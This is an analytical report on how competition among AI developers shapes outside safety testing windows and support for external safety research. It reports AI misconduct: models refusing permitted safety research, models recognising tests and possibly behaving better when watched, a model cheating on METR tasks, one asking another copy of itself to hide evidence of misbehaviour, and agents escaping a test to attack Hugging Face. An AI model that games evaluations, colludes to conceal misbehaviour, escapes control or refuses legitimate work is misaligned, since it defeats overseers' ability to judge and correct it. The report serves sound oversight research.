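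The three working days also cover only the UK institute's misalignment tests, which examined whether the model would act against its developer's or users' intentions. Between them, the two government institutes also examined weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability and Anthropic's safeguards. The UK institute may well have had the model for longer than those three days.

The rows since September 2024 show neither a steady decline nor steady improvement. No row after GPT-5 is as long, but part of the fall after August 2025 comes from a change in who appears in the table. The long windows in 2025 were all METR's at OpenAI, while the later rows mostly involve Anthropic, the government institutes and SecureBio. GPT-5 is the only one of these models for which METR could have had 20 business days, the period that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

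Faster releases don't explain the pattern in any simple way. OpenAI released o3 only 48 days after GPT-4.5, and METR had two to three weeks with it. GPT-4.5 came 168 days after o1-preview and METR had seven days. Anthropic left 56 days between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 73 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the UK institute had more time with Opus 4.5. In both companies, the shorter gap went with the longer window. (These gaps count only models in the table, and both companies released others in between.)

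The timing of rivals' launches is also mixed evidence on whether a close race shortens testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month, and METR had about a week with each. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart, and METR had two weeks with the OpenAI model. A handful of cases can't settle the question, and managers also respond to the launches they expect from rivals, which outsiders can't work out from the actual launch dates.

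### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing assessment

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo had at most 12 days before the release, eight of them weekdays. Anthropic does not state how long Apollo could use either checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than the gap between receiving the checkpoints and the release.

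In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, and it is a serious problem for anyone testing a model for scheming.

Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a deception rate of 2.5%. If it recognises all of them, the evaluator will measure zero, even after running ten times as many of the same tests. The evaluator needs either tests that the model can't distinguish from real use or a way to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

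Apollo reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6. It gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. The summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card tells readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic went ahead with the release without a result from Apollo, but nothing in the summary indicates that Apollo asked for an extension or that Anthropic refused one. Apollo did not estimate how long the experiments would take. Two more weeks might have been enough, or the problem might have needed months of research, which no evaluator could fit between a finished model and its launch. Anthropic said that it remained interested in testing with Apollo and others and in working on evaluation awareness.

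The UK institute produced results on Opus 4.6 in its three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company, and found no instances of sabotage. Opus 4.6 also refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute could work this fast because it already had a set of tasks and could compare the new model with two earlier ones.

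Its results on evaluation awareness show how a quick test can mislead. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its predecessors. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that models were becoming less aware of tests. But when the institute asked the model which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo reported high levels of verbalised awareness in the same model, so how often the model mentions tests evidently depends on the tests or the checkpoint. The institute warned that the model's awareness of being tested could have affected its sabotage results, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

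Anthropic's own researchers got around this obstacle by suppressing the signals inside the model that go with suspecting a test, then repeating some of their behavioural tests. They concluded that evaluation awareness may modestly reduce bad behaviour in testing, mainly when someone asks the model to do harm. To run this kind of experiment, an outside evaluator would need white-box access and days of testing time.

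Some outside work on Opus 4.6 came after its release. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks on 10 February, five days after launch, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. One of the report's central claims is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which drew partly on external testing, found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The UK institute's results can give that claim some support, but Apollo's own statement rules out using its results that way. METR's review could still correct a weak argument, but customers had already been using the model for weeks.

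### What a few days rule out

Evaluators with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse their existing tools, but they generally can't design new tests, adapt old ones to a new kind of model, or repeat tests that failed. Charnock and colleagues argue that this much time is usually enough to find only obvious vulnerabilities. Under the UK institute's classification, three working days is enough for only the lightest automated tests.

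A short access period also leaves evaluators less time for elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and supporting software that get the best performance out of a model. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well as usual when staff gave it experimental supporting software. An outsider with time to use only the standard software would have measured less than half of that performance. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, and a determined attacker has months after release to find the better setup.

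Evaluators may discover only after they start testing that they need to run more tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's tests, and when METR threw out those attempts, it had no data for several of the longest tasks. Its estimate of the length of task the model could complete was then 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be of much use. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, but to check, it would have to rewrite the tasks and run them again. METR doesn't claim that it ran out of time, so this case doesn't prove that the window was too short.

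Trials with human participants need even longer. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to plan a new laboratory procedure, some with the model and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded the plans. An outside evaluator with three working days would have had no time left for the grading.

Another of these trials shows how easily the time allowed can distort a result. Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus and counted their critical failures:

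| Model that experts used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 appears to help less than the model it replaced, but differences in the time allowed could account for the whole ranking, because more days always went with fewer failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra time may explain some of the differences. Anthropic's overall judgement probably still holds, because the average would have had to fall below 1.8 failures to cross its danger threshold. But the comparison between the two newest models is nearly useless, and an evaluator who has to run a trial in less time than the last one will have the same problem.

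A short window also leaves the developer little time to act on what evaluators find. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before launch. It gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. A company can adjust a filter or postpone a release in that time, but it could hardly retrain the model and have outsiders test it again.

Time pressure affects developers' own tests as well. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it and to fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic considered the risk small for this model, but warned that when time is short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It also skipped three of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark, partly for lack of time. So outside evaluators weren't necessarily the first to have their testing cut.

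### Depth against length

Some evaluators have learned a lot in a short time because the developer gave them more information. In its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR read the model's reasoning and received statements from OpenAI about the model's expected capabilities, its training and the tools it could use. From this information, METR felt able to conclude that further development along existing trends would pose low risk for about six months, at least for the dangers it was studying. More days of prompting would not have given METR what OpenAI told it about training, because that information wasn't in the model's output.

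METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not state how long METR had access to the model. Besides giving METR access, OpenAI told it about incidents during OpenAI's internal use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Because these incidents happened inside OpenAI, no outside evaluator could have found them by testing the model, however much time it had.

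METR found the incidents partly reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour and the company reports it, OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its chain of thought look good, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. The inference depends on OpenAI having shared what it found, which METR couldn't check from outside.

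By this reasoning, METR might become more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't distinguish this from a real improvement, since that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A longer window wouldn't help. Apollo, by contrast, needed more time with Opus 4.6, because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken time whatever information came with the model.

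METR has since moved some of its effort away from individual launches. In February and March 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, because of this depth, it could reach a conclusion without the caveats of its earlier projects. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at release. It wrote this for its supporters, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but the argument is sound. A company may use a model internally for weeks before customers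 see it, and a test timed to the launch comes too late for anything that goes wrong in those weeks.

The change makes a simple count of pre-release tests misleading. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports from 2025 on models METR evaluated in partnership with a developer, and two for 2026, up to late September, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Four companies showed METR their best internal models in 2026, so the drop in reports does not show that it was losing access.

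But a periodic assessment that ends in March can't show whether the safeguards on a model launched in June will hold. A developer under competitive pressure might also use its last company-wide assessment as a reason to refuse an evaluator more time with the next model. Public-interest organisations could then study the company in more depth but would lose their chance to find a particular model's faults before customers do.

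### Missing windows and unknown causes

Nearly all the disclosed testing periods are for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google has one entry in miclchen's list, from early 2024, and Meta has none. The list includes only models with a stated or approximate testing period, so it leaves out others that outsiders tested. It also can't include evaluators whom a developer never invited, although refusing access would be the most complete form of crowding out.

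It is hard to guess whether the resulting bias makes the typical window look too long or too short. A company that allowed three weeks has a reason to publish the figure, which would make the window look too long. But evaluators often mention time to explain why their findings are limited, which would make it look too short. METR did this when it wrote that it had done most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week.

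Staged releases make the figures harder to interpret. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group and described the time before general release as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". That period included OpenAI's own automated testing, so outside evaluators may not have had any more time. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after the first customers had access but before general release, so its work counts as pre-release testing only if "release" means general release.

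Even a complete set of dates wouldn't show why an evaluator got little time. Anthropic said it arranged outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice". The reason could have been a rival's plans, a late checkpoint, or poor scheduling. The need for engineering support may also limit testing time. Anthropic once said that working with METR required it to provide significant science and engineering support, though AI Lab Watch doubted that simply sharing the model could be so difficult. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much time the evaluator asked for, what launch date the developer had planned, and whether that date moved when a competitor announced a model.

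## How far developers support outside safety research

Developers also support outside research that isn't tied to a particular launch. They give researchers free use of their models, fund grants and fellowships, lend staff as mentors, release tools and sometimes write papers with outsiders. If competition harms cooperation mainly by making developers less willing to delay releases, it should reduce this support less than it reduces pre-release testing.

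### Credits, fellowships and released models

In *AI labs can boost external safety research* (July 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, listed what each developer was doing for outside researchers. Anthropic had given some researchers about $1,000 each in API credits, which pay for using its models from other software. OpenAI had let outsiders fine-tune GPT-3.5, meaning train it further on their own data, and had shown GPT-4 to a few safety researchers before release. Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download. Google DeepMind had done the same with Gemma and had also released tools for studying Gemma's internal activity. Stein-Perlman listed nothing for Microsoft or xAI.

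Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic each run a credit programme and a fellowship for safety researchers:

| Programme | What a researcher gets | Who can apply | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | People at universities, research organisations and non-profits that do research | Public models |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | A stipend, computing resources and a mentor for almost five months | Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside OpenAI | No access to internal systems |
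| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Public models |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor, for four months | People with research ability, with or without a doctorate | Mainly open-source models and public APIs |

The credit grants are small. Anthropic's own fellows can spend $1,000 on computing in two days. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, takes another four to six weeks to pay, so someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months. Anthropic reviews applications monthly and sometimes receives thousands in a week. Neither company's programme description gives the number of awards.

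Credits don't exempt researchers from the rules for ordinary customers. Safety researchers often have to ask a model for things that those rules forbid, and could lose their accounts for doing so. OpenAI offers an appeal. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company can exempt an account if the researcher already works closely with an Anthropic employee. Researchers with such a contact can therefore do work that others can't. Anthropic sends people who study jailbreaks to a separate programme that pays for reports of flaws.

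The fellowships have grown the most. Anthropic planned its first group, in March 2025, as a pilot of 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since. At current rates, each fellowship costs about $125,000 in stipend and computing, not counting mentors' time. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, including Petri, a tool other researchers can use to test models, and software for tracing the steps inside a model that lead to an answer.

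Fellows aren't employees, but they have limited independence because they choose from project ideas pitched by Anthropic's researchers. Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time, so the programme is also a way to hire, which gives a company competing for talent a reason to expand it. A September 2026 notice from USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists fellowships in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as in safety, so some of the programme's future growth may be outside safety research.

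OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship as a pilot on 6 April, without giving the number of places. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal safety teams. The New Yorker's report could at most have affected the timing, because a company can't design a fellowship in a few hours. The loss of internal teams could still affect outside researchers, because it may leave fewer staff to mentor the fellows.

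Google and Meta are harder to assess. Researchers at Google DeepMind, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, mentor for MATS Research, a non-profit that trains people to do AI safety research. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Meta's main contribution in Stein-Perlman's inventory was Llama itself. This support is unusually durable because anyone can download the model and Meta can't take it back. Researchers also get white-box access without asking permission. But findings from a downloadable model may not hold for a stronger one that its developer keeps closed.

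### Grants

Developers also pay into two funds that make grants to outside researchers. The older, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, so the companies gave only part of the total. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first round paid only for research on versions of models that developers had already deployed, so no grant in that round could delay a launch.

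The fund stopped accepting proposals for its second round in January 2025, but the Frontier Model Forum did not announce the grantees until December. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. They include Apollo Research and SecureBio, which also test the funders' models. The closure of the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund until the Forum took over in 2025, may have contributed to the delay. The Forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and its account of the fund mentions no new contributions.

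The larger fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and had no say in which projects won. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also among the named backers, but Google and Meta are not. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in summer 2026, but the fund is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to its website. The institute gives no reason there, and it is a government body, so the change of plan is poor evidence about competition between companies.

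In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains why it funds outside research. It argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and unfashionable ideas. Its fund therefore supports work in fields such as game theory and cryptography. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits a company with secrets to protect. A mathematician studying how a weak system could check a strong one doesn't need an unreleased model or an engineer's time the week before a launch. OpenAI can fund such work generously without any of the drawbacks that make it hesitate over a long pre-release test.

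Writers at the news site DIGIT called the £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, but a comparison within one company is fairer. OpenAI's $7.5 million is 3% of the $250 million it has set aside for an initiative to support science, which will give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic's programmes show a similar gap, with scientists offered up to $20,000 in credits in 2025 while safety researchers usually get $1,000. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because free use of a model costs its developer less than the list price and OpenAI's safety grant was money. But developers also have a commercial reason to favour scientists, because discoveries made with a model advertise it, while safety researchers may publish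 its faults.

### The joint work on scheming

Outside researchers can achieve much more when a developer's own staff join the project. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published joint work on whether training can stop a model from scheming. This is hard to determine because a model penalised whenever it is caught deceiving someone may become honest or may become better at hiding its deception, and the two look the same in a simple test.

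OpenAI supplied the training method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model a written set of principles and trains it to reason about them before acting. It also supplied o3 and o4-mini, two models it was already selling. Apollo contributed its experience in designing situations that tempt a model to act covertly. Staff from the two organisations developed the tests together. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, described in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) how they built one set of situations for training and another for testing. Without separate sets, a model could do well on the tests by learning the training situations.

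OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in frontier models, and training that reduced it without removing it. The paper describes the training method as early and includes attempts to make it fail.

Without OpenAI's help, Apollo could have tested the public versions of these models, but it couldn't have retrained o3 with OpenAI's method and measured the change. Apollo could have tried something similar on a model that anyone can download, but that wouldn't have shown whether the method works on the models OpenAI sells. Because OpenAI took part, Apollo could study the effects of retraining without OpenAI handing over the model.

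The results appeared five months after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, so no launch depended on them. Apollo had time for the kind of long experiment that it later thought Claude Opus 4.6 needed but couldn't fit in before that model's release. However, OpenAI was helping to assess its own training method, so the work is weaker as independent scrutiny than a test Apollo designed and published alone.

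One successful project doesn't show how often developers agree to such work. Outsiders see the published papers but not the proposals that a company rejected, or dropped when its engineers moved to a launch. Outsiders also can't tell from a paper how many hours the company's staff spent on it, the figure that would best show whether launches and joint research compete for the same people. Apollo did continue its relationship with OpenAI and went on to work inside the company in 2026.

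### Research that developers keep to themselves

Outside researchers also depend on what developers publish, even when they have no contact with the company. If developers don't publish their safety research, outsiders may spend a year repeating work that somebody has already finished, or neglect a problem because they assume the companies are working on it. In mid-2025 a participant in the MATS programme argued in *On closed-door AI safety research* that developers may be holding back important safety research for commercial gain, which the essay calls "safety hoarding". Its author is confident that developers keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

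The simplest commercial motive for withholding safety research is that some of it makes products better. A company that can stop its coding agent from cheating on tasks has an advantage over rivals whose agents still cheat. A company might also keep its methods private until regulators require such methods, so that it can comply before its rivals. Or it might hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because people would ask why its own models don't have it if it published the method. Fear of bad publicity could also lead a company to withhold research that describes a danger without offering a solution.

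The best evidence on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the report, former researchers said the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The embargo is stronger evidence than most because it is a rule rather than someone's impression. But it covers strategically important papers in general, and safety papers may be only a small part of those.

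Accounts differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled such pushback on several projects. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was describing a much wider range of work, mostly on practical problems such as abuse and hate speech. At Anthropic, two researchers told the essay's author that staff are largely free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

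The most ordinary reason research goes unpublished is that a good paper takes weeks to write, and a team that has fixed one problem in its own model may have another waiting. Security is a better reason. A company shouldn't publish a working method for getting round the safeguards on a model that people are using, and some research that helps oversee models also helps make them more capable. Lawyers may also be wary of a paper that describes a hazard in a product already on sale.

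A reader of the essay raised a stronger objection to the commercial argument. Customers will pay for reliability but, as with outside tests, have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. A developer would then gain little by keeping research on catastrophic risks secret. The essay's author replied that research on reliability and research on catastrophic risks overlap, because a model that takes computing power without permission is both an expense for the customer and a warning sign. This seems right for research on how AI agents behave, but less so for research on, for example, whether a model can help to make a virus, where concerns about bad publicity and security are likelier reasons for secrecy.

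Researchers could test some of these explanations, because they predict different things:

| Reason for not publishing | What it predicts | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping an advantage over rivals | Papers appear soon after a competitor publishes the same method | Outsiders, in part, from publication dates |
| Fear of bad publicity | Papers describing an unsolved problem wait longer for approval than papers offering a fix | Someone with the company's review records |
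| Danger of misuse | Unpublished work mostly concerns attacks that still succeed | An auditor bound by confidentiality |
| Lack of time | Short research notes appear even when full papers don't | Outsiders, in part, by counting notes and papers |

The essay suggests counting each developer's safety papers and other papers over time. This would show whether developers are publishing less safety research, but a falling count alone couldn't show whether the cause was commercial secrecy or overwork. Competition could also cause the overwork. If staff had no time to write because they were preparing the next release, that would be a clear case of crowding out, and outsiders would lose the research just as they would if an executive had decided to hide it.

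The self-driving car industry offers a precedent for the commercial motive. In a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a source of competitive advantage. The parallel is imperfect because these companies also use the crash data they guard to build their product, and they have to show that a car is safe before they can sell rides in it.

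### With no launch at stake

Some evidence since 2024 suggests that competition disrupts research ties less than it disrupts pre-release testing. Anthropic expanded its fellowship from a single pilot group to several groups a year while releasing models every few months. OpenAI started a similar fellowship 18 months after Anthropic's first. It may have been matching its rival, although both companies also need to hire from the same small pool of researchers.

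Another advantage of research on released models is that the developer has less control over what outsiders publish. Under one sample clause from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors, assessors need the company's approval to publish results from unreleased models, but can publish results from generally available models without it if the publication is non-commercial.

But competition hardly threatens the kind of support that has grown. Credits and grants cost money, and these companies can fund a $7.5 million grant more easily than they can spare engineers' time or share secrets. Outside research that needs engineers' time or access to secrets, as the Apollo project did, hasn't visibly grown in the same way. Anthropic still tells applicants for credits that it reserves unreleased models for a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partners.

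Developers can also drop research ties more quietly than pre-release testing. If a developer skips a test that it ran for its last model, readers can see the gap in the next system card. Nobody notices when a particular joint paper doesn't appear, because nobody was expecting it. Whole programmes can stop with little trace, because a company usually replaces the old description with the new one. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that applications for its credits were open again "after making updates", but didn't say in the notice how long they had been closed or what had changed.

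The data can't settle whether research ties do better or worse, because they come largely from the companies' own descriptions of what they offer, with few budgets, no record of staff hours, and no count of refused requests. The best near-term test may be whether OpenAI renews its fellowship, which ends on 5 February 2027. OpenAI called it a pilot, so it can let the programme lapse without breaking a promise or delaying a product.

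## What staff, evaluators and experts say about the cause

The people involved may know why an evaluator got little time, which dates alone can't show. OpenAI staff and outside testers have talked to journalists, Anthropic has given reasons for changing its own policy, and experts have judged how dangerous the race between developers is. Many of them describe hurried testing or companies that put speed first, but far fewer can show that competition from a rival changed a particular decision.

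### The testers who spoke to the Financial Times

In a Financial Times article of 11 April 2025, eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" to evaluate a new model, work that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the testing time as six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One current tester called the new approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

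TechBriefly also reports that testers found some concerns with GPT-4 only after two months. This detail matters more than the totals because it links the length of testing to what testers found. A one-week test using the same methods would probably have missed those concerns.

The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, which can involve training a model further on dangerous material to see how much harm it could do. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints and then changing them before release.

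The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly also names DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download. All eight people complained about the shorter testing, but it isn't clear how many of them blamed competition for it.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no standard required the extra training. A spokesperson referred the newsletter Obsolete, which had asked about the story, to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In these replies, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing but didn't address whether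 competition had contributed to the shorter schedule.

The eight people had good reasons to stay anonymous, since outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI and need its goodwill to get the next model. But because they are anonymous, readers can't tell what each person was in a position to know. A tester knows when the model arrived and when the results were due, but probably wasn't in the meeting that set the launch date. Staff could also lack information. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A tester or employee with such limited knowledge could be right about having five days and still be guessing at the reason.

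Testers have an interest in asking for more time, just as OpenAI has an interest in calling its schedule balanced. Hindsight may also make GPT-4's testing look better than it was. According to Windows Central, one of the newspaper's sources recalled more thorough testing when the technology was less important. But although GPT-4's testing was spread over six months, many of the outside testers were individual experts who probably spent little more than a day each on it.

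### METR's remark on o3

OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times story. METR said it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would bring out better performance from the model.

METR made this remark on the record, so it supports the eight anonymous sources' complaints about time more strongly than another anonymous source would. But METR gave no reason for the short time, so the remark isn't testimony about competition. METR's testing time also doesn't quite match the newspaper's description of "days". OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work took 15 days, about twice as long as METR had with GPT-4.5. Other testers may have had much less time than METR, or "days" may have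 described the worst cases.

METR also said that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage risk. A longer testing period would have addressed its first complaint but not this one.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has been more open about the influence of rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

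Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The same reasoning appears in the models of AI races.

This is the clearest evidence that competition influences a developer's safety decisions. Anthropic made the statement under its own name, and it made having a lead over rivals a condition of pausing. The admission was also embarrassing for a company that promotes itself as focused on safety. But the risk of being overtaken by rivals is a flattering reason for a company to give for continuing to build and sell new models, so it may not have been the only one.

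The policy covers pausing development, not how long outsiders get to test a model. If Anthropic would continue development without adequate safeguards when a rival is close, it would presumably also be reluctant to hold back a finished model for two more weeks of testing. But that is an inference, and it is complicated by Anthropic's commitment seven months later to embedded evaluators. The company could therefore cite rivals as a reason not to pause and still give outsiders more access.

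### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped onto the internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

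The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

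Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI. One is that its testing was a public nuisance. The other is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which, despite its name, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. Bonta isn't accusing OpenAI of cutting corners to beat a particular competitor.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He says the steps OpenAI has taken since July include publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

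Neither Bonta nor OpenAI blames competition, and neither has much reason to. Bonta needs to show that OpenAI made bad choices, and citing market pressure would spread the blame. OpenAI would gain little in court by admitting that it hurried because of Google. The suit is also about the safety of OpenAI's own testing, so it offers little evidence about how OpenAI treats outside evaluators. Its main value as evidence may come later, if the case reaches the stage where each side has to hand over documents. Internal messages about launch dates could then show whether anyone shortened a test because of a rival, and they would be far better evidence than recollections.

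### What experts think

In one recent survey, AI experts rated competition among the most serious dangers. The survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

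The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were four of the five risks that experts rated most severe:

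| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competition shares the highest severity score. The experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut its chance of catastrophe by more than half, compared with roughly two fifths for the other three dangers. They may have thought competition is easier to restrain than the others. The comparison is loose because the researchers described these efforts in a single sentence, so each expert could have imagined different ones.

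The survey is much weaker evidence on whether competition causes unsafe releases, because that claim was part of the question. Competitive dynamics were defined as a race between developers or states that increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems. An expert who doubted this could have given a low rating, so the high average shows that few respondents had strong doubts. But respondents weren't asked whether developers cut outside testing, internal testing or something else.

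The ratings may also reflect who answered, because experts rated only the risks they said they understood, and people who study races between AI companies probably worry about them more than most. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

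The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes more cautious claims about competition. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries. The report says that companies "may face" a trade-off between faster releases and reducing risk, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. For the claim about market share, it cites a mathematical race model and the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield on cooperation between developers, neither of which documents what happened when a company actually delayed a model.

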